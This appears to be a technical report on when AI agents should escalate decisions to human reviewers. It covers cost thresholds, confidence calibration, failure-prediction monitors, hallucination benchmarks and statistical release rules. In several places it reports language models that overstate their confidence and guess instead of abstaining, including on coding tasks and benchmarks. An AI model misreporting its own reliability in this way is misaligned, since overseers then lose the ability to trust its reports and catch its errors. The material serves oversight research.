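- escalate: c_l + h·c_w + d·W

The agent should choose the cheapest option: acting, abstaining or escalating. Suppose abstaining costs $10 and each hour of waiting for a review costs $0.50. For a hard request, acting costs $32.40 and an immediate review costs $7, so the agent should escalate. If the wait exceeds six hours, the review costs more than $10 and the agent should abstain.

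Waiting is far more dangerous for a driverless car. At motorway speed, the car travels nearly 300 metres if a remote operator takes ten seconds to respond. If the car is unsure about an object in the road, slowing down or stopping is usually better than driving on while it waits for an answer. The comparison changes if stopping is also dangerous, as it may be in a tunnel.

An agent that is missing information can often search for it before asking anyone. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this choice for several agents that share one person, with separate costs for searching, notifying the person, getting an answer and waiting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a missing order number is in the customer's old emails, and that a search finds it 60% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. Each failed search makes it less likely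 that the number is there, so the chance falls to 17% for the second search and 8% for the third. At some point another search is no longer worth its cost.

Apart from uncertainty, an agent may have reason to ask early if it has other work to do, since the person can answer while it carries on. The same study found that the best order for answering questions depends on everything in the queue, so no agent can work out its own priority alone. A policy that estimates how the tasks in each pair delay each other had average costs 18–31% lower than three common rules across 864 simulated cases. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that the agents know their chances of finding the information, so the reduction could be smaller in practice.

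Queues also raise the effective cost of a review. If the shop has only two reviewers, who again never err, they can handle 960 requests a day at one minute each, but the rule would send them 2,000. Their time is best spent on all 500 hard requests and 460 of the awkward ones. Reviewing one more awkward request means giving up another review that would have saved $6, so a review effectively costs $6 instead of $4, and the threshold drops from 93.3% to 90%.

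Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, build this into a rule for social networks, where reviewers are extremely scarce. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. Their algorithm sends a post to review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the AI exceeds the delay that reviewing it would cause for other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. Fixed thresholds do worse because they send too many posts when reviewers are busy and too few when reviewers are idle.

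Lykouris and Weng also point out that reviews produce training data. If the refund agent never escalates a routine request, the shop may never learn that the agent has started getting some of them wrong. So it can be worth escalating a few requests that the cost rule would leave to the agent.

### How language models decide when to escalate

A developer can set the threshold in ordinary code or let the language model judge when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families make that judgement. Each model had to predict real human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Moral dilemmas about driverless cars served as a secondary check.

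In the test, the model first read a case with a hint from a simple statistical model, such as that 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved, and made a prediction. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. Because the hint included an accuracy figure, the researchers could study how a model used that figure separately from how well it judged its own accuracy. They sampled 250 cases for most conditions and fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses a 50% escalation rate.

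The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right. Thresholds also differed widely within model families. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points above GPT-5-mini's, and the two Qwen models' were 56% and 81%. Some models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly with accuracy, so a single threshold only roughly summarises their behaviour.

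None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because this part of the test gave the models no information about costs. A threshold of 53% would suit a shop where an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% would suit one where it costs 11 times as much. In practice, though, a company that replaced one model with another could get a very different number of escalations without changing its policy.

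To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, the researchers removed the accuracy hints from the prompts, measured the escalation rates again, and found which stated accuracy had previously produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75–80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low in some conditions and up to 27 points too high in others. The method is indirect and assumes that a model's unstated confidence affects escalation in the same way as an accuracy figure in the prompt.

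The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the best threshold for answering at 75% confidence. They also tried giving the models more room to reason. The table shows how often each model made the better choice under that weighting.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
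| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Both models did best with the two changes together, although the runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini chose the higher-cost option about one time in eight.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, meaning they trained it further, on worked answers that convert the hint's accuracy to an error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. For example, with a hint that gives 91% accuracy and a cost ratio of four, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, which is below 1, so the model should act. The fine-tuned model made the right choice in 98–100% of cases for every dataset and every way of describing the costs. This included the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

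This result shows that the model learned to use an accuracy figure correctly, but not that it can estimate its own accuracy, because the hint supplied that figure. A few lines of code could do the same arithmetic. Without the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the steps but made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, which tended to be too high.

Even 84% overstates how well the model chooses. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any invented accuracy figure below that leads to escalation, which is usually right. At a ratio of four, where the threshold is 75% and the exact accuracy matters, the model made the right choice only 48–68% of the time.

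*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had to rely on their own confidence. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points and an abstention scored zero, so a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). At a penalty of 100 points, that threshold is 99%. The models almost never abstained, even at that penalty, and telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference. Stating the costs may have worked better for DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju because their models had a reliable figure to use in the calculation.

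Wang, Zhou and colleagues also applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards, rather than letting the models decide whether to answer. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models. Every score was still below zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have beaten them all. The scores were this low because the stated confidence was wrong by 47 to 85 percentage points on average. Putting the rule in code makes the system follow it, but the decisions are still poor if p is badly wrong. Both studies used mostly small or older models, so their figures may not describe the strongest current ones.

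### Catastrophic and hard-to-price errors

The rule also requires the cost of an error, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that such costs are usually unknown in practice. A rough estimate is often enough. If the shop's reviewers are accurate, its choice for each of the three groups of requests would stay the same at any error cost between $40 and $400.

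It is riskier to use one average cost for errors of very different sizes. If a mistake would cost $10, the threshold is 60%, and the agent can decide all but the hard requests. If a mistake could send $5,000 to a fraudster, the threshold is 99.92%, and even a request that looks routine should go to a person. The shop should therefore calculate the threshold from the amount at stake in each request.

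This approach doesn't work for catastrophes. Suppose an agent could cause $10 million of damage by deleting a database, and a review still costs $4. Escalating has the lower expected cost if the chance of a mistake is above one in 2.5 million. Nobody can estimate an agent's error rate on a single action that precisely, so the decision depends on a guess. The available data would fit both an error rate of one in a million, at which the agent should escalate under this rule, and one in ten million, at which it should act.

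Expected cost may also be the wrong measure. A one in 10,000 chance of losing $600,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $60. A large retailer can treat the two as equal because it makes enough such decisions for its losses to average out, but a small shop can't if losing $600,000 would bankrupt it.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a different objective for irreparable harm. Its agent maximises the probability of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. With a one in 10,000 risk per step, an agent that takes 10,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total risk to shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows. This is much stricter than the requirement in most learning theory, which applies only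 to the average loss per step.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its human mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often while its total risk approaches the mentor's. The related *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method, in which the agent acts when the situation is close to one the mentor has already advised on and otherwise asks.

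The method depends on familiarity, so it would escalate a strange request even if the agent were 99.9% confident about it. It also doesn't require the agent to observe the probability of a catastrophe, which is impossible in practice, only whether one happened. But the guarantee holds only in the long run and assumes a mentor who answers immediately. It also limits the agent's risk only relative to the mentor's, so an agent with a careless mentor can still be dangerous. For a particular action, such as deleting a database, a company can skip the calculation and require human approval however confident the agent is.

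## Whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong

The refund calculations assumed that the agent knew p, its chance of being right, for each group of requests. A real agent has to estimate p from a confidence score, which is useful only if it has both calibration and discrimination.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the refund agent reports 95% confidence on every request and gets 95% of them right. Its calibration is perfect, but the shop can't use the score to choose which requests to escalate because it never changes. With the shop's threshold of 93.3%, the agent would act on everything, which costs $30,000 a day instead of $12,800. An agent that reports 60% whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong is poorly calibrated, since its scores are far too low for its successes and too high for its failures, but its discrimination is perfect. The shop could release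 every decision with a score of 60% and never make an error.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The agent that always reports 95% gets 0.5. If its score separated the routine, awkward and hard requests, it would get 0.87.

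Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If past records show that an agent is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a program can replace 90% with 70%. This kind of correction keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve discrimination. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of whether its code was correct. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to one, but the AUROC was still only 0.58.

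### The risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a system handles the cases in which its confidence is above a threshold and hands off the rest. A risk-coverage curve shows the released error rate at each level of coverage. The table gives points on the curves for three versions of the refund agent, each 95% accurate overall.

| Coverage | Same score for every request | Score that separates the three groups | Perfect ranking |
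|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 5% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 80% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 40% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

When the score separates the groups, escalating the hard requests lowers the error rate among released decisions to 2.4%, and escalating the awkward ones as well lowers it to 1%. A stricter threshold doesn't lower the rate further, because the remaining requests all have the same score and the threshold removes right and wrong decisions in the same proportion. To get below 10 errors a day by tightening the threshold, the agent would have to decide fewer than 1,000 requests and escalate more than 9,000.

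If the most confident group is also the most accurate, no threshold can lower the released error rate below that group's error rate. Statistical methods can guarantee that a threshold meets a given limit only if such a threshold exists. The shop therefore needs either a more accurate agent or a score that picks out the 80 errors among the routine requests.

For the same reason, a good AUROC can be misleading when the target is strict. The agent's 0.87 comes mostly from ranking successes on routine requests above failures on awkward and hard ones, rather than from finding errors among the routine requests.

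### Five sources of a confidence score

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. A developer can estimate a model's confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, or by calculating the entropy at each token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. These scores take almost no extra computation, but the developers of many commercial models don't disclose the probabilities. The scores also depend on wording. A model may almost always conclude that a refund is due and still give each sentence a low probability because it could phrase the decision in many ways. *Certainty robustness* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which a high probability reflects what sounds plausible from the training data rather than what is true.

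One variant is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of the reply "true" as its confidence. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) proposes asking instead whether the information so far is enough to establish the answer. That question would suit a refund request with no order number, where the most likely answer may be right but the agent has no basis for paying.

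An even simpler method is for the developer to ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which works with any model. But the model generates this number as it does any other text, and the number can be almost the same for every task. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success on a set of coding tasks before starting them. Its estimates averaged 99%, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks.

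A developer can measure agreement by running the same question many times and counting how often the answers match. This reveals uncertainty that changes the answer between runs, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. The score is also coarse when there are few samples. In Sethi's tests, three extra answers allowed only four possible scores, so many cases tied at the top, where the threshold matters most. If an agent takes real actions, the repeated runs must not carry out those actions.

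A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while it works, to predict whether the output is wrong. To train a probe, engineers need access to those activations and a set of past answers marked right or wrong.

A separate verifier examines the finished work. It may be an ordinary program that compares a refund with the original order, or a language model that reads the whole case. If the verifier is the same model as the agent, it may miss the mistakes that the agent missed.

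### Tests on agents

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals in five models that answered hard questions by searching the web. The models had between 27 billion and a trillion parameters, and all had open weights, so the researchers could read the token probabilities. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with about 0.70 for the best score based on token probabilities. For two of the models, the researchers also measured agreement among eight runs. Agreement did somewhat worse than stated confidence on web searches, but one version of the measure did better on expert-level exam questions.

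The same signals were nearly useless earlier in the run. Halfway through, none had an average AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, agents abandoned their line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and an average of 8.5 times per run, so their earlier confidence concerned a search they later dropped. At the last step, confidence was 15 points above its earlier average in runs that ended in a right answer and six points below it in the others.

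The last-step score could help a refund agent that pays at the end of its work, but not the travel agent program that cancels a flight before looking for a new seat, because that program takes the irreversible step while the score is still uninformative.

Results on programming are much worse. Kaddour and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 a hundred difficult software tasks. A second copy of each model then read the finished code, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

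| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC after the work | AUROC before the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models did slightly better when they judged the task before anyone had attempted it, although they had less information. The researchers suggest that plausible code makes the reviewer more confident. With only a hundred tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The overconfidence is too large to be due to chance, but newer models may be less overconfident.

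The type of task is one likely reason that Li and colleagues found good discrimination and Kaddour and colleagues found almost none. An agent searching for a headmaster who later became an ambassador can compare each candidate with the clues in the question. A reviewer who can't run the code has no similar way to check whether it will pass hidden tests. A refund decision is closer to the search task if the agent can compare the request with an order record and a written policy, but not if the decision depends on who broke the item.

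Other comparisons rank the methods differently. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested predictions about individual steps in simulated household tasks, a text game and an online shop. Average token entropy had AUROCs of 0.74, 0.67 and 0.81. After a statistical adjustment, the stated confidence of untrained models was close to chance in all three settings. Training the models on the outcomes of their actions made their stated confidence more predictive, with an AUROC of 0.72 in the text game, but the gain in predicting whether whole tasks would succeed could not be distinguished from zero. The entropy of the last token alone was no better than chance in two settings and worse than chance in the shop.

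A developer therefore can't pick the best signal from published rankings and has to measure the candidate signals on the agent's own work. Consistent with this, Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had improved on one of their benchmarks but not on the other.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

An AUROC calculated across many tasks reflects the ability to recognise both hard tasks and failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's success rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, although it uses no information that distinguishes one run of a task from another. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50.

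Across large collections of runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945. But monitors that observed the early part of a run scored only 0.50–0.55 on comparisons between runs of the same task by the same model. They would have needed to score about 0.84–0.93 for stopping bad runs early to save computation.

This is a serious objection to using such monitors to interrupt an agent, but a weaker one to using confidence scores for escalation. The shop receives each request once, so a score that identifies hard requests is useful even if it can't predict which of five attempts at the same request would fail. It will still miss the random failures on easy requests, and those set the lowest error rate on the risk-coverage curve.

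Confidence in each step is also a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed, even if it is perfectly calibrated. An agent might be right on 90% of its steps and report 90% confidence in each. If a single error fails a ten-step task, the agent completes 90% of its tasks when all its errors fall in the same tenth of them, but none when every task contains exactly one error.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined real runs of up to 50 steps by four models. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late steps.

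### Confident errors and unfamiliar requests

Any method that escalates on low confidence misses errors that the agent makes with high confidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a 70% threshold would have released most of the failures. Only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

When the reviewing model was told to look for bugs, the share of failures that it gave at least a 70% chance of being correct fell from 72% to 45% across the study. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a failing one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the change 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally, and a simple correction to the scores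 would have done this better. The other two models became better at separating good code from bad, but the evidence for that improvement is weak.

Agreement between models is not a reliable safeguard either. On 87% of the tasks, the three models made the same prediction about success before the work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Sethi cites an audit by Ding that found agreement between answers is least informative in overconfident frontier models. These are the models a company would most likely want to leave unsupervised.

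Probes can detect information that does not appear in a model's output. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6–0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. But a probe that detects an error may not predict whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers inserted errors into the work of three small models. Probes detected the errors with an AUROC of about 0.99, but scored 0.49–0.53, close to chance, at predicting which errors would make the final answer wrong. A system that escalated whenever such a probe detected an error would send reviewers many cases that were going to end correctly.

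Detecting an error does not correct it. In one of Sethi's tests, a check that reworded the question and compared the answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.99. Using the check took more than four times as many model calls as running without it, but did not change the result of any task. Asking the model for a replacement answer helps only if it fixes enough wrong answers to justify the extra model calls and make up for the correct answers it replaces with wrong ones.

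Unfamiliar requests can cause several warning signals to fail at once. Suppose fraudsters start using a new kind of forged receipt that the model can't distinguish from a real one. The model processes the request as it would a genuine one, with high token probabilities, a stated confidence of 99% and the same decision on every repeat. If a probe or calibration correction was fitted to last year's requests, its data include no examples of the new forgery. A novelty detector may flag requests that look strange but miss a good forgery because it looks normal. A verifier that checks the payment record has a better chance of catching the forgery because it uses information that the agent's confidence doesn't reflect.

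### Why training and scoring reward guessing

Models could avoid some confident errors by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way developers train and test models encourages them to answer anyway. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues start their argument with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large amount of text. Some facts, such as the spelling of common words, follow a pattern that the model can learn, but others, such as a stranger's birthday, are arbitrary. A false date looks just like a true one, so a model that can't tell them apart will sometimes produce a false one. Kalai and colleagues treat this as an ordinary classification error. The error rate in pretraining sets a lower limit on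 the rate of confident falsehoods, according to the summary of their result in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing right on each of 100 questions, it will score about 10 points by guessing, while giving about 90 wrong answers, and zero by saying "I don't know" every time.

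Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding separate tests for hallucination would leave the old incentive in place. Each question would come with a confidence target t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points. Answering at 80% confidence loses one point on average, while answering at 95% gains half a point.

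This is the same threshold as for escalation, measured in points instead of dollars. Scoring this way gives developers a reason to build models that use their confidence well, although Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that stating a penalty was rarely enough to make models abstain. Better scoring also can't help when a model is confident in a wrong answer, since a model that wrongly estimates its chance of being right at 99% will still answer at t = 0.9.

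### AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall on which a model can decline to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly when the benchmark launched. In October 2026 the firm replaced questions that had become too easy, so earlier and later scores are not comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) also gives the benchmark 15% of the weight in its overall index of model ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues recommend.

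Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, but it is easy to misread as the share of its answers that are false. If a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, although only a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

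In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50% in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. For four models, these figures are enough to work out how many questions in 100 each model gets right and how many it gets wrong.

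| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

The numbers are approximate because they come from rounded scores. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer chances to guess. For a company that releases answers without review, the last column is closer to the rate of errors it releases. None of these figures predicts errors at a refund desk, where the agent can look up the order and the policy instead of relying on memory.

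A low hallucination rate may also mean that a model declines too often. A model that declined every question would score 0%. On the version of the benchmark used before October, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Argon scored 4% but left half the questions unanswered or only partly answered, and the results don't show how many of those it could have answered correctly.

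Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5, and on that score Fable 5.2 leads with 67 and Argon is last of the four with 46. If the same answers were scored at t = 0.9, Argon would lead with about 30 points, Carbon would have about 15, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would fall below zero.

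## Limiting the error rate of what is released without review

A shop can safely use an unreliable confidence score if it checks the decisions that would be released based on that score. A release rule determines which of an agent's decisions take effect without review, for example all those with a score above 0.9. To test a rule, the shop applies it to a sample of requests, asks experts to mark the decisions it would release as right or wrong, and counts the errors. This tests the rule directly, so a score of 0.9 doesn't have to mean a 90% chance of being right. If the rule would release too many errors, it will probably fail the test, and people will keep deciding the requests it would have covered.

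### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for turning a model's scores into guarantees. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) describes the basic version, which produces a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An engineer might collect 999 cases with known answers and score how badly the right answer fits the model's output in each. The 900th-lowest score becomes the cutoff, and the set for a new case includes every answer that scores no higher. The guarantee requires the new case and the old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The score of the new case's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance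 of being among the lowest 900.

If the shop releases a decision whenever the set contains only one answer, more than 10% of the released decisions can be wrong, because the 90% applies to all requests together. Suppose 40% of requests get a single answer and the rest get larger sets, which nearly always include the right one. The sets can miss the right answer on up to 10% of all requests, and almost all of those misses fall among the released 40%, so up to a quarter of the released decisions are wrong. When *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested sets of this kind on two small models, 24.5% and 12.1% of the released answers were wrong. The test inputs differed from the calibration data, which probably accounts for some of those errors.

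Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of loss, but its standard proof requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold gets stricter. A stricter threshold can raise or lower the released error rate, because it may remove right decisions as well as wrong ones. Wang, Ye and colleagues constructed a case in which choosing the loosest threshold that looks safe on the sample leads to a released error rate above the target (*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, 2026). With many thresholds to choose from, one may also look safe by luck. Learn then Test addresses this by testing each threshold as a statistical hypothesis.

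Some methods limit only the average error rate over all the calibration samples the shop might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that one sample can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. For example, a method meets a 1% limit on average if half the samples lead to an error rate of 0.5% and the other half to 1.5%. A shop that calibrates once needs a stronger guarantee, such as a 95% probability that the error rate of the rule it adopts stays within the limit. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a method with such a guarantee for neural networks in 2017.

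### Approving a release rule

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, give a procedure with the stronger guarantee. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. The shop fixes its candidate rules, an error tolerance α, and an acceptable probability δ of approving a bad rule.
2. It runs the agent on pilot requests, a random sample of the work the agent will do.
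3. Experts mark the decisions that the rules would release as right or wrong.
4. For each rule, the shop calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. It approves the rule if this probability is small enough, after a correction for the number of rules.
5. It adopts the approved rule with the highest coverage. If it approves none, people decide everything.

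The probability in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution. If a rule released m pilot decisions and k were wrong, it is

P = Σ C(m, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k.

If the true error rate is α, the probability of seeing no errors in m independent decisions is (1 − α)ᵐ. For 299 decisions and a tolerance of 1%, this is 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495, just under 5%. So 299 released cases without an error support an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, provided the shop fixed a single release rule in advance. If one decision is wrong, the shop needs 473 cases to support the same conclusion.

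Testing more rules makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. If 20 rules are all bad and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of rules. Each of the 20 must then pass at 0.25%, which takes 597 error-free cases instead of 299. Cho and Sun use a less conservative correction, the weighted Holm method. It starts with the rule that has the strongest evidence relative to a weight fixed beforehand. After each approval, it divides δ among only the remaining rules, and it stops at the first failure.

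*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) avoids the correction for multiple testing by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. To approve any bad rule, the procedure must approve the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ.

Suppose the refund agent's score separates routine, awkward and hard requests, and the shop accepts a 3% error rate. The shop tests three rules on 1,000 pilot requests with δ = 5%, so under the simple correction each rule must pass at a significance level of about 1.7%.

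| Rule releases | Pilot decisions released | Errors | Probability of so few errors at 3% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 800 | 8 | 0.0001 | Approve |
| Routine and awkward | 950 | 23 | 0.17 | Don't approve |
| Everything | 1,000 | 50 | Over 0.99 | Don't approve |

The agent's true error rate is 2.4% across routine and awkward requests combined, so releasing both would be within the tolerance. However, 1,000 pilot requests are too few to establish this. With 10,000 requests and the same proportions, the probability falls below 0.001, and the shop can raise coverage from 80% to 95%.

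More labels can't get the shop to its real target of one error in 1,000, because the agent gets 1% of even the routine requests wrong. Kotte shows that a system with an error rate of μ on all cases must hand over at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them to keep the error rate of released cases within α. For the shop this is 4.9%, even if the score ranked every error below every correct decision. With real scores, the share is far higher. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and found an acceptable threshold for only 7–11% of them, depending on the statistical test. In the main run, every accepted threshold kept the error rate within its target on new data.

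### Generating and verifying answers

Cho and Sun designed their procedure for workflows in which one model generates an answer and another verifies it. The verifier scores the answer from 0 to 1 and comments on it. If the score reaches the threshold, the workflow releases the answer. Otherwise the generator revises it, and if no version reaches the threshold within a fixed number of rounds, the task goes to a person. A release rule consists of a threshold and a round limit.

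A stricter threshold can increase the error rate of such a workflow, because it changes which answer the workflow releases. Cho and Sun prove this with an artificial example of three tasks, in which the generator's second answer is always wrong and its first and third are always right.

| Threshold | Task A | Task B | Task C | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | 1 of 3 |
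| 0.50 | Second answer | Second answer | Third answer | 2 of 3 |
| 0.75 | Third answer | Third answer | Third answer | 0 of 3 |

Allowing more rounds can also help or hurt. On a set of hard financial questions, 13.5% of the answers that reached a score of 0.90 in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first reached it in a later round.

The procedure therefore tests each threshold on the answers it would release. It assigns each pilot task a threshold at random and runs the workflow until an answer passes that threshold. An expert then marks the answer. The mark counts towards the threshold's error rate under every round limit high enough for the answer to be released, but not towards the error rates of other thresholds, which might have released a different answer.

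Cho and Sun tested the procedure on 8,495 questions about financial reports. GPT-5.4 mini, with its reasoning turned off, wrote the answers, and the stronger GPT-6 Luna verified them. Cho and Sun combined three thresholds with ten round limits to get 30 candidate rules, and set the error tolerance at 5% and δ at 10%. Accuracy rose from 53.6% in the first round to 88.7% in the tenth, and releasing every final answer would have given an error rate of 11.4%. They repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of labels and evaluated the chosen rules on 1,000 questions they had set aside.

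| Labels | Average coverage | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The results were nearly all-or-nothing, which the averages don't show. One rule, which required a perfect score from the verifier within ten rounds, released 25% of the test questions. With 1,000 labels, the procedure chose this rule in three of the 30 runs and escalated everything in the other 27. With 5,000, it chose the rule in 29 runs. The workflow was just as good with 1,000 labels, but they provided too little evidence to approve the rule. Looser thresholds released far more answers and so used up most of the labels, leaving roughly one in eight for this rule.

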